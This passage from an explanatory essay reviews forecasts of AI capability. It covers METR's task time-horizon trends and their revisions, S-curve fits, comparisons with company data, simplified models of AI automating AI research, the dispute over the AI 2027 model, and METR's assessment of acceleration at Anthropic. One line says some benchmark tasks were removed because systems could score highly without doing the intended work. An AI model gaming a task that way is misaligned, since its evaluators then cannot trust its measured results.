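Here p is the chance that the system completes a task that takes people t minutes. The constant α reflects the system's ability, and β sets how quickly its success falls each time the task length doubles. The two sides equal zero when p is 50%, so the time horizon is

h = 2^(α/β)

For example, a system with a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 0.6 would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of 4-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be 12 minutes.

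A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average over tasks, and the model's chance of success can differ widely between them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The second fit is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons:

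log₂ h = a + b·d

where d is the system's release date and 1/b is the doubling time. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) note that METR reported an R² of 0.98 for this line, meaning that the release date accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms. They also point out that the second fit treats the horizons from the first as if they were exact.

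Extending the trend line to a future date is an extrapolation, and the logistic fit used to estimate each system's horizon can involve one too. If a system completes most of the longest tasks, its fitted curve crosses 50% near or beyond the longest task lengths in the data. In May 2026 METR added a notice that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon of 12 hours had an interval from 5 to 66 hours because there were too few hard tasks to set a tighter upper limit.

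### Forecasts for November 2026

The leading system in March 2025 had a horizon of about one hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public systems had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The table shows the horizons that several doubling times would have predicted for November 2026. One column starts from the one-hour horizon of March 2025, and the other from the estimated 5.3-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

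| Doubling time | Origin of the estimate | Forecast from March 2025 (hours) | Forecast from November 2025 (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Systems released from 2019 to early 2025 | 7 | 17.5 |
| 131 days | Systems released since 2023, revised tasks | 25 | 37 |
| 4 months | Middle of a faster range noted in METR's original report | 32 | 43 |
| 89 days | Systems released since 2024, revised tasks | 117 | 93 |

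Extended from March 2025, the 7-month line was too low by a factor of almost four, while the 4-month line came close. The horizon rose from 1 hour to 27, which is 4.8 doublings, or one about every 4.2 months. METR's original report had mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported it. The 131-day and 89-day rates date from early 2026, so forecasts that apply them from March 2025 cover a period that METR had already partly observed.

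The forecasts from November 2025 avoid that problem but are less decisive. METR's interval for the starting horizon was 2.8 to 12 hours. With a 7-month doubling time, that becomes about 9 to 40 hours after a year, a range that includes the outcome. The longer comparison is stronger evidence against the 7-month rate, because its starting interval of 32 to 106 minutes leads to a forecast of 4 to 13 hours.

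Fitting to a shorter, more recent period did not always improve the forecast. Forecasts using the rate since 2024, the fastest in the table, were more than three times the outcome from either starting point. A short period contains few systems, so one unusually good or bad result can change the slope a lot.

Forecasters who allowed for a change of pace also had mixed results. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of about 2.3 hours. Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024 and about 210 days historically.

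When the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra set the median higher because recent progress might have been faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* revisited the forecast after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the release of Opus 4.5. By November, the best result was 27 hours, close to the original median. The jump between the two Opus models had looked like a change in the trend, although measurement error could explain part of the jump.

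Small differences in the doubling time matter more over longer periods. METR had predicted that within five years AI systems would automate many software tasks that take people a month, or about 170 working hours. Starting from one hour in March 2025 and doubling every 7 months, the task length reaches 170 hours in mid-2029. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, it reaches 170 hours around September 2027. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the faster pace, about tenfold growth a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. Doubling every 3.6 months is also about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

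### How new tasks change the trend

A time horizon describes a system's performance on a particular set of tasks, so it can change if METR replaces the tasks, even when the system stays the same. The 27-hour result therefore reflects both progress since March 2025 and any difference in difficulty between the old and new tasks.

An earlier revision shows how large such an effect can be. METR's Time Horizon 1.1, released in early 2026, expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, many of them because the instructions were confusing or a system could score highly without doing the intended work. The number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed its testing software, but most of the changes in the horizons came from the new tasks and random variation between runs.

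| System | Horizon on the original tasks (minutes) | Horizon on the revised tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

When METR revised its tasks, its time horizon estimates fell for older systems and rose for newer ones, which made the trend line steeper. Between the first version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the original tasks and 6.5 times on the revised ones. The doubling time for systems released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the old horizons for the earliest systems instead of retesting them.

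METR considers the revised collection of tasks better, partly because it narrowed the uncertainty for recent systems. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the revised trend measures a slightly different quantity. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

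If a revision multiplied every system's horizon by the same number, the trend line would move up or down without changing its slope, so some errors affect the doubling time less than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

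Even with an error of that size, the original 7-month forecast would be too low. If the new tasks overstated the horizon by a factor of 2.3 relative to the old ones, 27 hours would become about 12 hours. That is still well above the 7 hours the forecast predicted, and it implies a doubling time of 5.6 months. The 4-month forecast, however, would be much too high.

The re-analysis could not test whether skill differences among the people who were timed bias the slope. If those who attempted the hardest tasks were more skilled than those who attempted the easier ones, the recorded times for the long tasks would be too short. METR would then underestimate the horizons of recent systems more than those of older ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the estimate. To separate progress from the change of tasks, METR would need results for the same systems, old and new, on both collections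 of tasks.

### An S-curve fitted to the same horizons

A longer record may also show that an exponential was the wrong curve. Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the data supported a levelling-off about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, the latest from November 2025:

h = γ / (1 + exp(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

This curve describes how horizons change over time, unlike METR's logistic curves, which describe how success changes with task length. The horizon grows almost exponentially at first, fastest at the inflection point, and then more slowly as it approaches a ceiling, the constant γ. Ge and colleagues found an inflection on 6 June 2025, so growth would already have begun to slow.

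The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors in the horizon of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they fitted the S-curve by minimising this error, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Squared errors in minutes give most of the weight to recent systems, which have longer horizons. A 50% error on the first GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon adds only 7 to the total squared error, whereas a 10% error on GPT-5's 138-minute horizon adds 190. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested both curves on the data used to fit them.

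They do not give a number for the ceiling, but it can be estimated from the inflection point, where a logistic curve is at half its ceiling. METR's original horizons for the systems released just before and after the inflection date were 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling is a little over 3 hours.

Later systems soon exceeded the ceiling. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours, although its interval included the ceiling. For Opus 4.6, the whole interval was above it. A horizon of 27 hours is about eight times the ceiling, and the change of tasks is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

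Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two components, in which an AI system's basic abilities and its trained reasoning each follow an S-curve:

h = γ₁ · B(d) · (1 + γ₂ · R(d))

The model combines two S-curves, B for basic abilities and R for reasoning, and R is zero for systems without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for basic abilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's error was 203.69, which was larger than the single S-curve's. Its forecasts were similar to those of METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levelled off.

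The 7-month line from March 2025 gives about 5 hours for July 2026. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection point, and basic abilities should have been close to their ceiling by then, so the two-component model probably allowed a horizon of about 10 hours. The November result is also evidence against this version, though weaker than against the first.

These results do not refute the argument behind the model. Ge and colleagues prove that multiplying several evenly spaced S-curves can produce rapid, roughly exponential growth until the last component reaches its inflection point, after which the total levels off. A long exponential record may therefore come from a series of separate breakthroughs, and we cannot tell from it whether another will arrive. They expected a plateau only if no new breakthrough occurred, so higher horizons could also mean that one did.

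Their stated aim was to show that exponential forecasts were fragile, not to provide a rigorous forecast of their own. They considered continued exponential growth plausible.

METR rejects a logistic trend because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. When an exponential reaches the value x, a logistic curve with ceiling K that began the same way has reached x / (1 + x/K). When the exponential reaches 3 hours, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours is only 3% below it, which is far less than the uncertainty in any measured horizon. The later results therefore rule out the ceiling near 3 hours, but not a ceiling of several hundred or several thousand hours. Scaling laws have a similar problem when the fitted runs are too small to show the floor.

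### Unequal steps on the human-time scale

METR's first fit assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f that converts human time into difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Their more detailed model also gives each task its own difficulty, since one task can be much harder than another for an AI system even if both take people the same time. Related tasks can share part of that difficulty, and repeated attempts at a task can be correlated. If attempts were independent, METR's usual type of model would predict that about 60% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

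The fitted curve was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning those tasks were about equally hard for AI systems. Elsewhere it was close to a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds 1 unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where each doubling adds only 0.2. There are 3.9 doublings between 2 and 30 minutes, so a system needs less than 0.8 units of extra ability to cross that range. The next 3.9 doublings, from 30 minutes to 7.5 hours, require 3.9 units. If ability grew at a constant rate, the first increase would take a fifth as long as the second and would look like a burst of progress on METR's chart.

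Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods on unseen tasks by repeatedly withholding about a fifth of the task families, fitting the models to the rest and predicting success on the withheld ones. Both their models scored better on average than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the methods gave nearly the same success curves, so the flat region has little direct effect on estimates of the latest horizons.

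Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, which they describe as an empirical observation. Their models do not use release dates. They found that METR's horizons corresponded more closely to their estimates of underlying ability (R² of 0.996 after rescaling) than to the horizons from their own model. METR's line may therefore describe a steady rise in ability better than a steady rise in the length of task that systems can complete.

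The distinction matters for forecasts beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the data. A forecaster must extend the trend in ability and then convert it back to human time, using a part of f that nobody has measured. If ability rises by 1 unit every four months and each doubling of human time still adds 1 unit of difficulty, the horizon doubles every four months. If a doubling adds 2 units for longer tasks, the same growth in ability doubles the horizon only every eight months. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect the nearly straight relation to continue. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has steps of equal size.

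### Applying the trend to everyday work

Most people who use these forecasts care about ordinary work, which METR warns against equating with its tasks. These tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and criteria, while real work often depends on earlier conversations, other people and knowledge of a particular project. The people METR timed knew little about each project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for someone experienced in the job.

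In METR's original study, AI systems did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph* that no system in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those systems date from early 2025 or before, so the figure is weak evidence about current success rates. The gap in performance between tidy and messy tasks is more likely to persist than the 30% limit.

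METR also reports exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons for economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. These results support using the software trend as a rough guide to how fast systems improve in some fields, but not to how long a task they can complete there. Some kinds of task don't suit the method at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which the time humans took on a task was a poor predictor of AI success on video understanding and on a broad range of economic tasks.

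*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside AI companies to argue that forecasts based on METR's tasks greatly overstate what systems can do in real research. Naam found that AI agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

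Naam compared these lengths with estimates based on Epoch AI's capability index. In METR's data, five extra points on the index corresponded to roughly a doubling of the 80% horizon. Extending that rule gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, forecast horizons more than 100 times too long. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than these forecasts implied.

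The comparison is a useful test because it uses tasks that researchers wanted done. But the factors of 33 and 41 combine several differences. The longer horizons come from an extrapolated rule instead of direct tests, and they imply lengths of about 6 to 9 hours, beyond the 4 hours that METR's data gave for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Naam also notes that a generally skilled programmer is expected to need up to ten times as long as an expert in the field. Dividing by ten would reduce the factors to about three and four.

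The choice of 80% matters too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the middle of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon hardly grows, from about 13 minutes to 16. Success improved greatly on long tasks, which flattened the curve and put the 80% point much farther below the 50% point. The 80% values are rough because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the table, but the 80% horizon can grow slowly while the 50% horizon grows fast.

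The difference in level is also smaller at 50%, where METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's figures, although the two numbers describe different sets of systems. Most of that difference could come from experts working faster. The difference would still matter to anyone who reads a 27-hour horizon as the ability to replace 27 hours of an experienced researcher's work.

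Company data have other limitations as a test of the trend. Researchers choose which tasks to give to AI agents, and they may assign harder ones as the agents improve, which would make success rates rise more slowly than ability. The task lengths are estimates of how long a human would take. A change in the mix of work can also change the average success rate. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If a company assigned more of this coding and less monitoring, its average could fall even as its agents improved at both.

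These differences may reflect how developers train their systems. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that the same might not be true of work whose answers are harder to check.

METR added several tasks of the second kind in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says that in one task AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they were still improving. On evaluation design, METR rated newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above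 the bar", whereas those of a year earlier had been clearly below it. Such ratings show the direction of progress but don't provide a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

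## Simplified models of AI development

A trend line for released systems extends the past pace of progress without describing its causes. Developers now use AI systems to do AI research, which is changing one of those causes. If this speeds up the research, better systems arrive sooner and speed it up further, so progress can be faster than the old trend even if compute grows no faster than before. Forecasters have built several models of this feedback.

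### Three detailed models

Tom Davidson built one of the best-known simplified models of AI development while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. An earlier forecast estimated how much compute it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a human professional, and when larger training runs and better algorithms would make that possible. In Davidson's version, progress in algorithms and hardware also depends on research spending, and AI systems take over part of the research before they can do all of it.

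A central quantity in Davidson's model is the gap in effective compute between a system that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and one that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000. In the simulations, automation shortened the time to cross this gap by a factor of about 2.5. The model originally predicted AGI around 2040, but newer estimates of compute and algorithmic progress move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE model takes a similar approach and adds the wider economy, whose growth feeds back into AI progress. With median parameters, it predicts AGI in 2034.

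The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The original version estimated the effective compute needed to automate coding by extending METR's time-horizon trend. It has three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The stage ends with an "automated coder", defined as AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human programmers.
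2. AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete.
3. AI improves itself without human help, possibly until it reaches superintelligence and is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the third stage, better research taste speeds up progress, but each improvement takes more research effort than the last. Depending on which effect is stronger, superintelligence arrives within months in some simulations, while in others progress slows until more compute becomes available.

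Data support only some of the parameter values, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The new model predicted that coding would be fully automated about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had predicted. Its developers attributed more of that change to better modelling than to new evidence.

### From 33 parameters to 8

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, proposed a much smaller version in February 2026. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8. It has two equations:

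dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · [log(C·S) − log E])

The symbols have the following meanings:

- S is the efficiency of the algorithms and C is compute, so C·S is the effective compute of the best AI system.
- f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.
- L is the amount of human research labour.
- α and ζ set how strongly research output responds to labour and to compute.
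- β sets how much harder it becomes to improve the algorithms as they get better.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which keeps f between 0 and 1.
- E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks.
- v sets how quickly automation follows from more effective compute. To raise f from 50% to 73%, effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v).

Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks. The model assumes the AI does them so fast that they never delay the rest. The human researchers all move to the other half, which then gets L/(1 − 0.5) = 2L, or twice as much labour as before. The work therefore goes at most twice as fast, however quick the AI is. Automating 90% of tasks raises this limit to 10 times as fast, and automating 99% raises it to 100 times.

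The effect on research output is much smaller because experiments also need compute. Kwa's ranges imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35. If α is 0.21, near the middle, doubling labour raises research output by 16%, and multiplying labour by 100 raises output by a factor of 2.6.

| Quantity | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026, f | 25–50%, which multiplies labour by 1.33 to 2 |
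| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of research output, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns to labour and compute, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

Kwa drew random values from these ranges and ran the model many times. The median date for automating 99% of AI research was late 2032, although a list of observations in the same note gives mid-2032. By 2035, research output had typically grown by a factor of 300 to 3,000.

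A rough calculation gives a similar date. With 1/v = 2.85, the middle of its range, raising f from 37.5% to 99% requires about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At the starting rates, compute and efficiency together grow 13-fold a year, so this takes 5.7 years and ends in late 2031. The time falls to 3 years with 1/v = 1.5 and rises to more than 8 with 1/v = 4.2. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, v and β affect the date most.

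### What the smaller model leaves out

The smaller model does not treat research taste as a separate skill, so Kwa uses it only to predict when AI could automate AI research, not how fast progress would be afterwards. The model never reaches full automation, and it assumes that extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another. These two simplifications tend to delay the predicted date of automation, but Kwa's formula for combining labour and compute brings it forward, because it puts no limit on what extra compute can achieve with a fixed number of people. The model also leaves out the wider economy.

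*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) highlights another quantity, the generation time, which is how long one turn of the feedback loop takes. Growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time quickly approaches zero. If every turn took at least three months, at most four would fit into a year, and each could multiply capability only by a finite amount. In Kwa's equations, a better algorithm increases automation immediately, with no delay for training a new system to use it. The AI Futures Model made the same simplification until August 2026, and adding training time made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

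### Agreement between models that share their guesses

Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This is useful to know about the larger model but is only weak evidence about the world, because two models can easily agree when they share inputs and the same basic idea of how AI research works. Unlike Smith and colleagues, who fitted FaIR to the output of climate models, Kwa did not fit the eight parameters to the larger model's output. Kwa calls the underlying assumptions "basically educated guesses", drawn from other forecasting models and from asking around. The assumed growth in compute after 2030 also approximates the larger model's.

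Kwa wanted to test the model on data from before 2026 but considers this infeasible, because AI did little AI research before 2025. Under the model's equations, with mid-range parameters and the same growth rates, f would have been about 9% in January 2024, and automation would have raised research output by only 2%. Estimates of algorithmic progress are far too uncertain to reveal a 2% change, so the historical record is almost useless for calibrating v, as data from a period of steady policy were in Lucas's inflation example.

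### Faster-than-exponential time horizons

Kwa left time horizons out of the smaller model because the larger one was extremely sensitive to them. One parameter in the larger model sets whether each doubling of the horizon takes more or less time than the one before. Changing this parameter alone could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

An earlier example comes from the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. In its faster version, the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. After n doublings, the time elapsed in months is

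t = 4.5 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

t never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months. The table shows the time needed to reach a horizon of 10 years of human work, one of the forecasters' thresholds, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
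| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Lowering the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion delays the date given by the faster curve by only eight months, so the curve's shape determines that date almost regardless of what AI systems can do at the start.

The horizon required for an automated coder is also uncertain. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, partly because of new horizon measurements and shorter estimated doubling times. He had also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 impressive.

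Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their use of time horizons has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and forecasters strongly disagree about whether the trend should be faster than exponential. They prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Raising uplift minus 1 from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

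Uplift is easier to relate to automated coding than a time horizon is, but it is hard to measure. A starting uplift of 1.04, Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, would move the date to spring 2030. Staff surveys at Anthropic imply a doubling time of about two months, which would move the date to spring 2027 if the starting uplift were 2. Lifland and colleagues think employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

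### The dispute over the *AI 2027* timelines model

In June 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. The model's authors replied.

| titotal's criticism | The authors' reply |
|---|---|
| The faster-than-exponential curve had a large influence but little justification. | Their reasoning was underdeveloped and poorly presented, but they now think the curve deserved more weight than they gave it. |
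| One argument for the curve, based on shorter delays before companies release their systems, actually implies slower growth. | Lifland agreed to remove the argument. |
| Applied to earlier years, the model gives implausible research speed-ups and does not match past horizons. | A bug caused much of the problem. After the correction, the faster curve matched past horizons much better, but the exponential curve matched them worse. |
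| Many other curves fit the same data and lead to very different futures. | They agree, and want other people to publish alternative scenarios. |
| People should not base major decisions on a model with so little conceptual or empirical support. | People have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. |

The critique was right that the model was unreliable. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, along with a few smaller changes, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. Fixing one bug that titotal had found accounted for about nine months of that shift. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, still high enough to support the authors' view that people should take the possibility seriously.

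The corrected model's match with past horizons is modest evidence for the faster curve. The authors had not tested the model on earlier years before publishing it, and they say they were lucky that the corrected version did well. They also point out that the past horizons come from a single noisy trend that combines three benchmarks.

Their main argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such a system, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. This is sound if such a system is possible, but it doesn't show when the faster growth begins or justify the 10% figure.

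Later measurements do not settle which curve is more accurate. Over the 20 months from March 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months implies 4.4 doublings, and the faster curve implies 5.6. METR's results imply 4.8 doublings of the 50% horizon, but METR changed its tasks during that period, and the *AI 2027* model used 80% horizons. The curves will be easier to tell apart after another year, when they will differ by about 4.7 doublings.

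In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked many predictions from their wider *AI 2027* scenario. They found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

None of these comparisons measures the feedback itself. The best available evidence on it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

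The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has sped up 1.9 times since October 2025, as measured by scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

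METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but warned that this figure was very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much of it came from the feedback.

Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers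 go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements and uncertainty.

The index has limitations too. Its tasks are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. A slow baseline would make later progress look faster, even without any help from AI.

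### Comparing the measured speed-up with the models

METR's investigation measured how fast a capability index rose, checked whether training compute had grown faster, and estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. Its published results do not give the model quantities f, v, α or β, a measure of research taste, or the amount of effective compute that full automation would require.

Several combinations of these quantities could produce the same speed-up. In Kwa's model, automating a share f of tasks multiplies the rate of software progress by (1/(1 − f))^α. Attributing 80% of the measured 90% increase to AI gives a speed-up factor of about 1.7. If α is 0.35, this requires automating 78% of tasks. If α is 0.21, it requires automating 92%, which is equivalent to having about 12 times as much labour.

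Anthropic employees using its best internal model also reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR considered their informal answers very weak evidence. The amount of code a company produces is a more objective measure, though it is also hard to interpret. Kwa (2026) considers Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the quality of the code and the amount needed for a given task stayed about the same, standard economic models imply that AI more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

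Kwa's equations predict an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.2 by November 2026 if every parameter is in the middle of its range, and about 1.8 if every parameter is at the most favourable end. An actual speed-up of 1.7 would suggest that Kwa's central guesses were too cautious. This comparison favours the model because it treats all capability growth as software progress, when part of it comes from compute. But if the total acceleration was only 1.3, at the low end of METR's range, the AI-driven part would be about 1.24, close to Kwa's central prediction.

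Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who built the AI Futures Model, were also surprised. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 in November 2026. When they kept only the simulations that matched that speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median was later. Most of their simpler extrapolations pointed to the second half of 2027 or mid-2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

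Nayak and colleagues filtered climate emulators in a similar way, and the remaining parameter sets still produced widely different projections of warming at the end of the century. The AI forecast has a weaker basis because the recent speed-up is an uncertain estimate and the model had given it a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues examined possible faults in both the model's parameters and its form but reached no firm conclusion. If the form is wrong, the simulations that match the speed-up may do so for the wrong reason, and the later dates they project would be unreliable.
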